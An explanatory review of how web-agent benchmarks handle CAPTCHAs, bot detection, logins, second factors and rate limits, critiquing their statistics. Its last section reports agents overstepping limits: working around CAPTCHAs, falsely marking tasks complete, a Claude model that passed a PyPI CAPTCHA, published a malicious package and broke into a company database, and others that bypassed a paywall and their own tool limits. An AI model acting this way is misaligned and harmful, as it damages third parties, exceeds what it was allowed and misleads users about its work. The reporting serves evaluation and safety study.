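### Detection rates without human error rates

Roundtable's earlier benchmark shows how much an overall detection rate can hide. It combined five tasks with three types of bot (traditional scripts, browser automation tools and AI agents) and ran each combination ten times, for 150 sessions per detection system. The systems identified between 33% and 87% of the bots. Roundtable's own product detected the most, followed by reCAPTCHA v3 and hCaptcha, with FingerprintJS Pro and Turnstile last.

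Each type of bot accounted for a third of the sessions. A system that caught every traditional script and nothing else would therefore score 33%, and one that caught everything except the AI agents would score 67%. The published rates aren't broken down by type, so readers can't tell from them how well each system detects agents.

Refusals also affect these results. hCaptcha shows a puzzle when it cannot confidently classify a visitor, and Roundtable counted every session with a puzzle as a detected bot unless an AI agent solved it. Many agents refused to try, but most could solve the puzzles easily when they attempted them, so Roundtable calls hCaptcha's result an upper bound.

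The test didn't measure how often each system mistakes a person for a bot. This makes a high detection rate hard to interpret, because a system that flagged every visitor would catch 100% of the agents. Roundtable acknowledges this omission and adds that other researchers can't easily repeat the test, because the data come from live browser sessions.

*Bot tools caught 3.1% to 14.8% of disguised AI agents* (Rijo, 2026) reports a more recent test by another vendor, Resemble AI. Six competing tools caught few of the agents, while the company's own product caught at least 98.8%. As in the earlier comparison, the company didn't report the number of visits or how often the tools misclassified people.

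When most visitors are human, a bot detection system with a low error rate can still flag more people than agents. Suppose 100 of a site's 10,000 visits come from agents. A system that catches 99% of the agent visits and wrongly flags 2% of the human visits will flag 99 agent visits and 198 human visits. To avoid blocking that many people, a shop might choose a more lenient setting than a vendor would use in a test. An agent could then get through on the shop's live site even though the same product had caught it in the vendor's test.

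## CAPTCHA tests on simulated pages

CAPTCHAs that run in the background, such as reCAPTCHA v3, are hard to study away from real sites because they learn from real traffic. Visible puzzles are easier to study because researchers can write their own, put them on a page they control, and give every agent the same ones as often as they like.

Results vary too much between puzzles for all CAPTCHAs to count as one level of difficulty. The five-tier test put all its CAPTCHA pages in one tier, where the two agents scored 10% and 5%. In a later test with ten kinds of simulated puzzle, Claude Sonnet 4.6 typed out distorted text correctly every time but never put a scrambled picture back in order.

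### Old puzzles and new ones

Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) made 225 puzzles of 20 types for *Open CaptchaWorld*. They imitated commercial CAPTCHAs because the companies that make those don't publish them. People solved 93.3% of the puzzles. The best of nine models, OpenAI's o3, solved 40.0%, and the others solved between 5.0% and 25.0%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was also in the five-tier test, solved 10.0%.

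All nine models could pick out a particular animal, but nine of the 20 CAPTCHA types, including counting dice and clicking icons in order, were too hard for any of them. Luo and colleagues left out distorted text and simple image sorting because ordinary recognition programs can already solve them. The agents would probably have scored higher if those types had been included.

The researchers also graded each puzzle by the number of steps a person needs, an average of 2.94. As with ordinary page controls, the number of steps can be a poor guide to what agents find hard. Holding down a button counts as one step, but only Claude 3.7 Sonnet managed it.

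The scores are less precise than 225 puzzles would suggest. According to Luo and colleagues, each run covers every type exactly once, so o3's 40% probably means eight puzzles out of 20. The 95% Wilson interval for that score is 22–61%. For the two models in second place, at 25%, it is 11–47%, so o3's lead could be partly luck. The overall scores also don't quite match the results by type. OpenAI's o1 scored 5.0%, or one puzzle in 20, but it is listed as solving five types.

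The easier types didn't stay difficult for long. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 solved the animal puzzle every time. On "Bingo", where the player must complete a row on a grid, newer models reached 80–90%, while only two of the nine models in the 2025 test had solved it at all.

The same group then designed 27 new types of puzzle. People solved nearly all of them, while the agents' success rates were in single digits. Models of the same generation could therefore score 100% or less than 10% on a "CAPTCHA" test, depending on the puzzles. The low figure partly reflects the design, because the group tried its candidate puzzles on a model first and kept the types that were difficult for it.

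Liu and colleagues call it a critical failure of the defence if an agent solves even 50% of CAPTCHAs, because a single success lets the agent in. The same rate would frustrate a user, whose agent would get stuck on half the puzzles. A CAPTCHA can therefore be too weak to keep bots out and still ruin a large share of benchmark runs.

### Ten families of puzzle

*HLL*, short for "Humanity's Last Line of Verification" (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026), is the most detailed of these tests. It tested eight models on ten families of puzzle. The agent sees the page, acts on it, sees the result and continues until it submits an answer or runs out of steps, attempts or time. The time limit is 20 minutes per puzzle.

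The table gives success rates in per cent when the puzzle is on a clean page at normal difficulty.

| Puzzle | Mean of eight models | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Type out distorted text | 84.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Drag a jigsaw piece into its gap | 55.5 | 97.8 | 76.5 | 96.3 |
| Align a slider | 54.0 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 68.5 |
| Solve a logic or arithmetic problem | 53.3 | 96.3 | 67.5 | 73.8 |
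| Select all images of one category | 47.3 | 98.0 | 72.8 | 98.0 |
| Choose the patch that completes an image | 44.5 | 98.3 | 73.3 | 96.8 |
| Click objects in a picture in order | 43.0 | 96.5 | 85.8 | 43.5 |
| Rearrange a board to get five in a row | 38.0 | 63.0 | 88.0 | 61.5 |
| Swap tiles to restore a picture | 25.3 | 96.5 | 53.8 | 36.5 |
| Click icons in order | 21.0 | 55.5 | 28.3 | 25.3 |

Distorted text, the oldest design, stopped none of the three strongest models. Even the best model failed almost half the time when it had to click icons in order. The models also have different weaknesses. Opus did better than Gemini on eight CAPTCHA families and tied with it on text, but Gemini was 25 points ahead on the board puzzle.

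An agent's success rate on a real site would depend on which puzzles the site uses and how often. If the site shows family f in a share w(f) of cases, and the agent solves a share S(f) of those, its overall rate is

S = Σ w(f) × S(f).

On a site with only two kinds of puzzle, selecting images and clicking icons, GPT-5.4 would solve about 91% of puzzles if nine in ten involved selecting images, but about 33% if nine in ten involved clicking icons. HLL gives all ten puzzle families equal weight, which is reasonable for a benchmark but doesn't reflect how common each puzzle is on the web.

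Song and colleagues also looked at why runs failed. Weak models misread the text or images. Mid-level models often recognised the right target but clicked or dragged in the wrong place. The strongest models mostly failed because they lost track of an order or of a puzzle that changed as they worked on it. Agents make many of the same mistakes on pages without CAPTCHAs, and they also struggled with sliders in ComponentBench. A low score on visible CAPTCHAs can therefore partly reflect page difficulty.

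### A harder puzzle, a cluttered page, a check on the record

HLL varies three things besides the family of puzzle:

- **Difficulty.** Five families have a harder version, with more images to choose from, for example, or less room for error. In the picture puzzle, two pairs of tiles are in the wrong place instead of one.
- **Clutter.** All ten families also appear on a page with ordinary web content around the puzzle. A second level of clutter adds decoy buttons.
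- **Interaction check.** In eight families, the simulator can record the agent's actions and check whether they support its answer.

There are 33 combinations of family and setting: ten clean, ten cluttered, five hard and eight with the interaction check. The published scores cover each factor separately, so they don't show how an agent performs on a hard puzzle on a cluttered page that also checks its actions.

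The rule for success depends on whether the check is on. In the static setting, only the answer matters:

S_static = 1 if the submitted answer is correct, and 0 if it is not.

In the dynamic setting, the record also has to pass:

S = S_static × V,

where V is 1 if the record satisfies the rules for that family and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose an agent submits the right position for a jigsaw piece, but the record contains no sign that it ever moved the piece. Then S_static is 1, V is 0, and the attempt fails. If the agent does drag the piece but leaves it in the wrong place, S_static is 0 and the attempt fails whatever the value of V.

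The rules vary by family. On the board puzzle, for instance, every change must be a legal move. Some families also reject an attempt if the agent keeps repeating the same mistake.

### Averages over different families

The next table gives the three strongest models' average scores. For the hard variants and the interaction check, it also gives each model's average on the same families without that factor. The averages in the "same five, normal" row come from the scores for individual families.

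| Setting | Families | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean page | 10 | 90.0 | 73.8 | 70.0 |
| Cluttered page | 10 | 79.2 | 65.8 | 70.4 |
| Hard variants | 5 | 62.0 | 24.0 | 37.0 |
| Same five, normal | 5 | 97.8 | 73.7 | 79.2 |
| Interaction check | 8 | 23.8 | 45.0 | 26.3 |
| Same eight, no check | 8 | 88.0 | 71.3 | 65.8 |

On the five puzzle families that have a hard version, Opus's score fell about 36 points, from 97.8 on the clean version. Subtracting its hard score from its overall clean score of 90.0 gives a drop of only 28 points, because the overall score includes clicking icons and rearranging the board, the two families on which Opus did worst and which have no hard version. For GPT-5.4, the drop is 42 points on the same five families, compared with 33 when using the overall clean score.

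Comparing scores from different families can also make the ranking appear to change when it didn't. Gemini led GPT-5.4 on clean pages, 73.8 to 70.0, but trailed it on hard puzzles, 24.0 to 37.0. GPT-5.4 was already ahead at normal difficulty on the five families used for the hard puzzles, so these scores don't show that it overtook Gemini because it performed better under the extra difficulty.

The test with clutter covers all ten families, so its overall scores can be compared directly with those from the test without clutter. Opus lost 10.8 points and Gemini lost 8.0, while GPT-5.4 gained 0.4. GPT-5.4's scores on some families changed much more, rising from 68.5 to 100.0 on sliders and falling from 61.5 to 26.0 on the board puzzle.

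Decoy buttons and background text are unlikely to make a slider easier to align, so some of these changes probably come from chance or from differences between the puzzles in each set of runs. Song and colleagues collected the results in separate batches and don't report how many puzzles each score is based on, so it is unclear whether losses of eight or eleven points are larger than the normal variation between batches.

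### Why the best model came third

The interaction check changed the ranking even though the families were the same. Opus fell from first (88.0 without the check) to third (23.8 with it), and Gemini rose from second to first.

Under the success rule, a correct answer counts only if its record is also acceptable. Dividing a model's score with the check by its score without it therefore gives a rough estimate of the share of its correct answers that had an acceptable record. The estimate is 27% for Opus, 40% for GPT-5.4 and 63% for Gemini. Of the three, Opus answered correctly most often, but on this estimate its correct answers were the least likely to have been reached in a way the simulator accepted.

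The effect differed greatly between families. Opus's score fell from 96.5 to 0.0 on restoring pictures and from 98.3 to 10.0 on sliders, but only from 63.0 to 60.3 on the board puzzle. Gemini kept about half its score on sliders and scored slightly higher than before on the board puzzle.

Gemini's first place is fairly secure, because it stays well ahead whichever family is left out of the average. The order of the other two depends on the picture puzzle, on which Opus scored zero. Without it, Opus would be second with 27.1 and GPT-5.4 third with 22.8.

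The 27%, 40% and 63% are only rough because the runs with and without the check were separate. Applying the check to the same attempts could only have lowered a score, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 15.3 without the check and 40.0 with it on choosing the missing patch, and GPT-5.4 rose from 36.5 to 50.3 on restoring pictures. Song and colleagues' published results also don't include the number of correct answers in the runs with the check, so some failures may simply have been wrong answers.

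Song and colleagues conclude that agents can't yet reliably substitute for people on protected sites, but the test has no human results for comparison. Gemini's score of 45.0 would look much better if people failed the interaction check a third of the time than if they always passed. The software that turns a model's commands into mouse and keyboard actions also affects the record, so the model may not be the reason an attempt is rejected.

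People don't solve every real CAPTCHA either. 爱范儿's *GPT-6击穿48道地狱级验证码，最聪明的AI，遇上最笨的人类* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which people were right 50–85% of the time, while published attacks on the same types of puzzle were right 85–100% of the time. The attacks used programs for particular puzzles, not web agents, but the human results suggest it isn't safe to assume that the missing human score would be 100%.

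### A 48-level game

The models tested in HLL are now well behind the newest ones. On September 7, 2026, Sharif Shameem of OpenAI Labs showed GPT-6 Astra completing all 48 levels of "I'm Not a Robot", a browser game by the independent developer Neal Agarwal. The early levels resemble ordinary CAPTCHAs. According to 爱范儿, later ones include parking a car, drawing a perfect circle and breaking up with a "girlfriend".

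No website uses the game's 48 levels to decide who may open an account or buy a ticket, but some reports treated the game as a test of real defences. Financial News' *'I'm Not a Robot' (OpenAI Astra)* (2026) said that Astra had passed all the CAPTCHA games used to prove human identity online. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Defeats CAPTCHA, Undermining Web Security* (2026) calls the game "the widely used CAPTCHA test".

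The demonstration also doesn't establish a success rate, because the number of attempts Astra made is unknown. If it played the game once and passed every level on the first try, 48 successes out of 48 would give a 95% Wilson interval of 93–100%. If it could repeat failed levels, a model that passes each level only half the time would also finish, after an average of 96 attempts. It's also unknown whether Astra played other games that it didn't finish, and people are more likely to post videos of successes than of failures.

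The video also doesn't show what software connected the model to the game, or whether the model worked only from the screen image (郑, 2026, *Astra 非机器人验证 48 关全通，再见 reCAPTCHA！*). If the model received the page's code as well, some levels may have been much easier than they looked.

郑 considers Astra's scores on standard tests better evidence. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which measures how accurately a model finds items on a screen, Astra scored 92.7%, compared with 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Clicking in the wrong place was a common failure in HLL, so Astra would probably beat GPT-5.4's 70.0 on clean pages. Astra's performance with the interaction check is harder to predict, because Opus 4.6 had excellent scores without the check but did badly with it.

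### What simulated pages leave out

A real site can refuse a visitor who has solved the puzzle. 郑 explains that with Cloudflare's Turnstile, a browser that completes the check receives a token, which the website's server must ask Cloudflare to validate. Each token works only once and expires after 300 seconds. Cloudflare may also reject a token because of other signs of automation. HLL's interaction check reproduces a little of this, but Song and colleagues state that they don't reproduce the full bot detection of a working site.

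The simulator leaves out the reputation of the visitor's network, which apparently helped simple scrapers get past Cloudflare in the honeysite study. HLL's scores don't depend on where the agent connects from, so they can't show whether a data centre address would lead to more puzzles or a refusal.

HLL also leaves out account history. A shop may be more suspicious of an account opened five minutes ago than of one with years of purchases. In HLL, the agent has no account, and the puzzle appears every time.

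Each site also sets its own policy on when to show a puzzle, how strict to be, and whether to accept agents at all. Yelp, for example, would require payment even from an agent with a perfect score in HLL.

Because of these omissions, a simulated score can overestimate or underestimate how often an agent would get into a live site. Suppose an agent solves 90% of the puzzles it sees. If a site shows a puzzle on every visit and rejects half of the visitors who answer correctly, the agent gets in only 45% of the time. If the site rates the agent's browser and network as low-risk, shows a puzzle on only one visit in ten, and accepts every correct answer, the agent gets in 99% of the time.

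The test instructions also differ from those users normally give. Luo and colleagues told their agents that the task was to solve CAPTCHAs, whereas a user who wants concert tickets may not mention them. An agent may also refuse to solve a CAPTCHA, as Claude for Chrome did in the honeysite study. A simulator would count the refusal as a failure, even though refusing doesn't show whether the model could have solved the puzzle.

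## Logins, second factors and rate limits

Researchers can test agents on hundreds of simulated CAPTCHAs, but they have published much less evidence about logins, second factors and rate limits. Most benchmarks sign the agent in beforehand or leave out sites with strict logins, and none seems to test rate limits on purpose.

### What a test behind a login needs

Suppose an agent has to turn off marketing emails on a shopping site. The researchers need a test account, its password and a known starting state, in this case with the emails switched on. They also need to reset the account after each run. Otherwise, once one agent has turned the emails off, the next can pass by doing nothing.

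Resetting a replica is quick, averaging 6.7 seconds in *WebHarbor*. On a live site, the company holds the account data, so researchers usually have to restore each setting through the site's own pages.

*WebSP-Eval* (Ramesh, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) tests web agents on 28 live sites, including Reddit, GitHub, Amazon and Steam. The tasks are about security and privacy, such as refusing cookies, hiding a profile or ending old sessions. Some of the 138 tasks have more than one starting state, which makes 200 test cases.

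The researchers created a Google account for testing and used it to open accounts on the other sites, with invented names and dates of birth. They then recorded themselves logging in and changing the relevant settings. Before each run, a script repeats the recorded clicks to sign in and restore the starting state. For tasks about ending old sessions, the script first opens five sessions.

Recording and checking one of these sequences takes about two minutes, but a site can break it at any time by changing its pages. Steam, for example, renamed a cookie menu during the experiments. An agent can also damage the account. When asked to sign out of Pinterest, Gemini 2.5 Flash deactivated the account, and replaying clicks on a settings page can't undo that.

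### Results after the login

Each agent had ten minutes and 20 actions per task, not counting scrolling and waiting. The researchers ran every test case once with directions to the right settings page and once without. The last column of the table covers 62 tasks that they tested from two starting states, with the relevant switches all on or all off.

| Model | Success with directions | Success without directions | Passed from both starting states |
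| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.5% | 82.5% | 47 of 62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.5% | 61.0% | 22 of 62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.5% | 61.0% | 20 of 62 |
| GPT-5.1 | 54.0% | 44.0% | 10 of 62 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25.0% | 20.0% | 4 of 62 |

Testing a task from both starting states reveals failures that testing from only one would miss. If the task is to turn a switch off, an agent that always clicks it once will pass when the switch starts on and fail when it starts off. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 19 tasks only from the "on" state and eight only from the "off" state. Ramesh and colleagues found that models often changed settings that were already correct.

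The agents were also inconsistent. For each model, the researchers repeated all the test cases it had failed, plus up to two successes per site, until each case had three runs. GPT-5.1 passed all three runs in 13% of these 157 cases. That figure understates its reliability, because most of the cases were chosen for having failed once. But of the roughly 46 cases GPT-5.1 passed on the first run, it passed both repeats in only about 20.

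An AI judge used screenshots and the agent's actions to decide whether each run had succeeded. It agreed with human graders on 95.5% of 200 sampled runs. Neither the judge nor the graders could check whether the company had applied the new privacy setting on its servers.

The script handles the login, so these scores measure what agents do once inside an account. The set-up also used tools to keep bot checks from interrupting the runs, so the results don't measure how often an ordinary agent would meet such checks.

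### Measuring the login itself

*WebArena-Pro* also skips the login. Its invented users have passwords, files and messages, but its tasks begin in a browser that is already signed in. Agents in ClawBench go through login steps on live sites, but Zhang and colleagues don't report a separate success rate for those steps. The five-tier test included the login, and Bhardwaj and colleagues gave their test accounts the same username and password on every site.

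*WebHarbor* comes closest to a controlled test of logins. It ran four small models on 226 WebArena tasks, first with automatic login and then with the username and password in the task description. The sites and tasks were otherwise the same. Without automatic login, the models' success rates fell by 1.8 to 4.9 percentage points, or roughly 4 to 11 tasks.

The effect of having to log in varied a lot between sites. The team's own model, WebHarbor-4B, completed 65 tasks with automatic login and 59 when it had to log in itself. On the Reddit replica, its successes fell from seven to one out of 26, while its total on the other four sites stayed at 58. It did slightly better on three of those four when it had to log in, which suggests that chance accounts for some of the differences.

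Login forms are probably a minor obstacle for the newest models when no bot detection screens the attempt. GPT-6 Astra passed 86.7% of WebHarbor's 306 test tasks according to scripted checks, and 95.4% according to an AI judge. Nearly a third of the tasks in the full collection require a login, but the team doesn't report Astra's results on those separately. Live sites also check the browser, network and account history, which replicas don't. No published test measures how much these checks alone lower an agent's login success rate.

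### Three kinds of second factor

A second factor can be a code in an inbox, a code on a phone, or a cryptographic key that never leaves a device, and what an agent must do differs greatly between them.

| Second factor | How it works | What happens in a test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emailed code | The site sends a one-time code to the user's inbox | An agent that may read the inbox can finish alone |
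| Authenticator app | An app, usually on the user's phone, calculates a new code about every 30 seconds from a secret it shares with the site | The agent waits for the user to enter the code |
| Passkey tied to a device | The device answers a challenge from the site with its stored key, usually after the user unlocks it with a fingerprint, face or PIN | The agent waits for the user to approve the login |

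To use an emailed code, the agent must leave the login page, open the mailbox, find the newest message, copy the code and return before the code expires. It may fail by choosing an old message or losing the login page, both ordinary problems in using websites. The test therefore measures whether an agent with permission to read the user's mail can move between two sites. That may be why Simular did about as well with emailed codes as with passwords alone in the five-tier test, though the samples were small.

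An agent with access to the mailbox can get both proofs of identity through the same browser, without the user's phone or any action by the user. Its success rate is very little evidence of how it would handle authenticator apps or passkeys, which are meant to require the user's own device and often the user's presence. If a passkey is tied to a device, an agent working properly has to stop and ask for help, which a benchmark that credits only unaided logins would count as a failure.

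No published benchmark seems to compare agents across different kinds of second factor. ClawBench excludes mandatory phone codes, while Web Bench counts second factors among its writing tasks. Ramesh and colleagues excluded sites that require a second factor, such as ESPN, because a person would have to step in. They also excluded banks, which require real personal information.

These exclusions make testing practical, but they leave the benchmarks with sites that are easier to log in to. A high score on those sites can't show how often an agent could complete a task on a bank's website or how much of the user's time it would need.

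### When the test triggers the limit

Repeated runs make results more precise, but they can also trigger a rate limit. If a site allows 50 page loads an hour from one network address and each run loads 15 pages, the first three runs use 45 of them. The fourth run loads five pages before the site refuses more, even if the agent does exactly what it did before.

If the researchers test one agent three times and then switch to another, the second agent will look worse. Alternating between agents spreads the refusals more evenly but doesn't prevent them. To stay under the limit, the researchers would have to start runs 20 minutes apart, assuming nobody else uses the same address.

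*OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a specification for how AI agents access software tools, gives a simple rule for such a limit. The server accepts a request at time t only if

N(t) < L,

where N(t) is the number of requests it has accepted from that client during a set period before t, and L is the maximum. Whether the server accepts a request therefore depends on earlier traffic, so runs that share a quota aren't independent.

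An agent that is failing a task may also reach a rate limit sooner. In ClawBench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made a median of 64 browser actions in successful runs and 120 in failed ones. Gemini 3 Flash made 45 and 74. Agents that keep retrying will usually send more requests to the site, although an action isn't the same as a request.

Software testers have the same problem when they send a service large numbers of automatically generated requests to find bugs. According to *Fuzzing REST APIs in Industry* (2026), the service may stop replying because the test looks like an attack. The testing tool EvoMaster therefore lets users limit the request rate, for example to 30 a minute, with at most one request every two seconds. The developers added the option for academic studies, but it also proved necessary in a trial at Volkswagen.

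Running several agents at once can cause similar trouble if they share a quota. *Rethinking HTTP API Rate Limiting* (2025) simulated independent programs sharing a quota and sending up to 1.6 times as many requests as the service was planned to handle. When the programs adjusted their waiting times to how busy the service was, they received 70–97% fewer refusals than with common retry methods but took 12–28% longer overall. The number of refusals in a test can therefore depend heavily on how the software schedules requests, as well as on the site's limit.

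### Refusals, slow pages and outages

A refusal, a slow page and an outage can all leave an agent with an empty screen. In the five-tier test, a site that missed the time limit counted as a failure, whatever the reason. Ramesh and colleagues count runs that reached a limit separately from other failures, but they combine the time limit with the limit on actions. Without directions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached one of these limits in 49 of its 78 failures. The count doesn't show whether the agent was waiting for a slow site in any of those runs.

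*WAREX* shows why the cause matters. It places software between the agent and the website to create faults. The table gives GPT-4o's success rates on three benchmarks.

| Condition | WebArena | REAL | WebVoyager |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No fault | 12.4% | 17.0% | 42.0% |
| Network error | 3.7% | 4.5% | 2.0% |
| Server error | 5.3% | 7.1% | 30.0% |

WebVoyager's agent coped better with server errors because its instructions sent it to Google when a site failed, but that didn't help when the network seemed to be down. Slow scripts hardly affected its score. Grouping these faults under "site unavailable" would hide large differences in their effects.

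The best response also depends on the type of error. When the researchers told the agent to refresh the page after an error, its WebArena score rose from 5.3% to 9.0% with server errors and from 3.7% to 7.1% with network errors. But refreshing after a rate-limit refusal sends another request to a site that is already limiting them. If the site gives no waiting time, *OpenPort Protocol* requires agents to slow down instead of retrying immediately, for example by waiting longer after each refusal.

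WAREX can simulate a rate-limit refusal, but its experiments used error 500, a general server fault, so its results don't show how agents respond to rate limits.

### The missing test of request rates

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested rate-limit errors separately from other faults, but on simulated tools for jobs like booking flights and managing support tickets, not on websites. Each type of fault had 80 runs. Agents succeeded in 75 runs with rate-limit errors, 78 with incomplete responses, 79 with timeouts and 77 with a mixture of faults.

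Gupta concludes that rate limits had the largest effect, and reports that they caused agents to abandon tasks instead of retrying. But the gap between rate limits and timeouts is only four runs, or 5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 3 points even if all the runs were independent. The errors occurred at random, at a rate set in advance, so an agent that worked slowly was as likely to get one as one that sent requests as fast as it could. The test therefore didn't measure whether agents can avoid a limit by slowing down.

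No web-agent benchmark seems to vary the request rate deliberately. *Back to Basics* offers the closest evidence, reporting that heavier traffic from one address brought more bot checks, but it doesn't show how many requests trigger a refusal, how long the refusal lasts or how agents differ.

### Charging agents in computation

A site can also slow agents down by making each visit require more computation. Proof-of-work makes the visitor's computer complete a calculation, but it stopped none of the agents in the honeysite study. *Throttling Web Agents Using Reasoning Gates* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes a puzzle that the agent's language model has to solve.

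Each puzzle is a list of clues from different subjects, and the first letters of the answers spell a hidden word. In an easy example, the clues lead to the *Iliad*, stratification, line, ethnography and sociology, which spell "isles". Harder puzzles have longer words and more obscure clues. A language model writes the puzzles in advance, and the site only has to compare the agent's answer with a stored one. The operator chooses how many puzzles to set and how many the agent must solve.

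Kumar and colleagues counted the tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process, used to write and solve puzzles. Writing one of the hardest puzzles took o3-mini about 4,900 tokens, and DeepSeek R1 needed about 46,000 to reach the correct answer. The researchers report a ratio of solving tokens to writing tokens of 9.2 for this pair, the highest in the study. The average ratio was 6.4 for models that reason at length before answering and 5.2 for other models.

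At an assumed price of $2 per million tokens, the 46,000 tokens used on one puzzle cost about 9 cents. A customer's agent could afford that to make a booking, but a company copying a million pages would pay about $92,000 if it faced a new puzzle for each page. The ratio of the agent's costs to the site's could be larger or smaller than the token ratio, because the price per token varies between models.

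The puzzles delay agents but don't keep them out. On a test website, the agent Browser Use got through in all ten attempts with each of two models, taking an average of 2 minutes 35 seconds with o3-mini and 4 minutes 50 seconds with o3. People succeeded in only two of ten attempts without internet access and six of ten with it, and took about 11 minutes. A site using these puzzles would therefore need another way to let people in, such as an ordinary login.

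Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that writing the puzzles still costs more than they would like, and that the system increases energy use for both sites and agents. They leave open how well it would work against well-resourced attackers. The measurements come from 2025 models, and newer models may need far fewer tokens.

In a benchmark, such a gate would be easy to mistake for a slow page or a slow agent. The delay with o3 would use almost half of the ten minutes WebSP-Eval allows for a task, and an agent that passed the gate but then ran out of time would count as failing.

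## What agents do when a site stops them, and the risks of live testing

Benchmarks usually give the same score to an agent that stops at a CAPTCHA and tells the user, one that spends ten minutes looking for a way around it, and one that wrongly reports that it has finished, although these outcomes are very different for users and site owners. One benchmark has studied how agents behave at a barrier, and several incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 add to the evidence. Benchmark designers disagree about which behaviour should count as a success.

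### A CAPTCHA and a consent banner

In *BrowserArena* (Anupam, Brown and colleagues, 2025), users submitted their own tasks. Two randomly chosen models attempted each task on the live web, and the user voted for the better attempt. All five models ran in the same agent program, Browser Use. DeepSeek R1 ranked first across 109 tasks from 98 people, although it was the only model that couldn't process screenshots.

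The users also commented on individual steps, and about 7% of their 218 comments concerned failures at CAPTCHAs and similar checks. To study these failures, the researchers built 220 tasks on the travel site Expedia, which reliably showed their agents a CAPTCHA. The tasks were ordinary searches, such as finding the cheapest hotel in Houston for certain dates. Another 80 tasks used the BBC's website, which reliably showed a consent banner. The banner is part of page difficulty, since any visitor can close it.

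When a CAPTCHA stopped them, the models often looked for another route to the information. An AI judge, o4-mini, checked the record of each run for 14 workarounds. It found at least one in every run by o4-mini itself, and in at least 95% of R1's runs, 77% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, 70% of Llama 4 Maverick's and 43% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. These figures may overstate evasion, because some of these workarounds, such as searching Google for a page, are also normal ways to start a task.

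Claude switched to a different website in 60% of its runs, and o4-mini in 5%. An agent that looks up the hotel price elsewhere accepts Expedia's refusal, though it may not be doing what the user asked, since the tasks named Expedia. An agent that keeps trying to reach Expedia's pages is trying to get around that refusal.

Anupam and colleagues suggest that o4-mini is better than the other models at getting around CAPTCHAs because it tried the widest range of methods. But they counted attempts, not successes, and an agent may try many methods because the earlier ones failed. None of the 14 categories covers an agent that stops and tells the user about the CAPTCHA, so the results don't show how often that happened.

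For the BBC tasks, the published percentages correspond to these numbers out of 80.

| Model | Noticed the banner | Closed it | Marked the task complete |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80 | 6 | 2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 14 | 3 |
| o4-mini | 73 | 13 | 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43 | 2 | 6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 | 0 | 43 |

R1 marked more than half of its tasks complete without detecting the banner. Anupam and colleagues write that R1 "consistently misleads users", which goes further than their evidence. R1 worked from a text list of the page's elements, which may still have included headlines that the banner covered on screen. The judge recorded only whether the agent reported that it had finished, not whether its answer was right, so some of R1's 43 answers may have been correct.

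Claude noticed the banner every time and marked only two tasks complete. A benchmark that relied on the agents' own reports would rank R1 first on these tasks and Claude last.

### A sign-up CAPTCHA during a cyberattack

Expedia searches are harmless even if an agent persists with them, but in September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which persistence did damage. Claude models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests that asked them to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a target computer. The models were told there was no internet access, but a set-up error had left it open.

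In one of these tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to register an account on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. It first had to get through a CAPTCHA (Capelouto, 2026, *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too*). A press account quoted in Schneier's *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (2026) describes a puzzle that asked for the shape that didn't match the others. The model went over the same images for so long that the challenge expired and it had to start again. At one point, it also failed to notice that the CAPTCHA had opened in a new window, an ordinary problem in using web pages.

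Schneier finds this hard to reconcile with reports that GPT-6 Astra completed all 48 levels of "I'm Not a Robot". Both can be true because the models and puzzles differed.

The CAPTCHA delayed Mythos 5 but didn't stop it. According to Anthropic, the model eventually registered an account and published three versions of a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a real security company's database. A test that scored only the sign-up would have recorded a success. Anthropic considers this incident the most concerning of the four.

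Throughout the run, the model wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic restarted the run from various points and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model's actions didn't change meaningfully until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic calls this tendency recklessness, meaning that the model keeps working on its task even when this could cause harm. In a simulated test based on the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

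These rates come from tests in which models were asked to carry out a cyberattack and ran without the cyber safeguards in Anthropic's released models, so they don't apply to tasks like booking a hotel. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

### Working around restrictions

More cases came to light in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models that exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data protected by an access token or a fee, or got around limits in their own page-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic calls the real-world impact minimal and considers the behaviour much less severe than the September incidents.

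Most of these cases are forms of what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction "instead of stopping" (Fortune, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). The cases don't show that Claude usually does this, because Anthropic was searching for unintended behaviour and wouldn't have included runs in which Claude stopped. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that Anthropic gives neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts it reviewed. Without those figures, nobody outside the company can calculate a rate.

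Kanchwala describes one such case in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation*. Claude obtained total vote counts from the US state of Georgia, without anyone's authorisation, through a dashboard whose data are normally sold. It didn't access or change any voter registration records. If a benchmark task had asked for those totals, a grader that checked only the answer would have passed the run.

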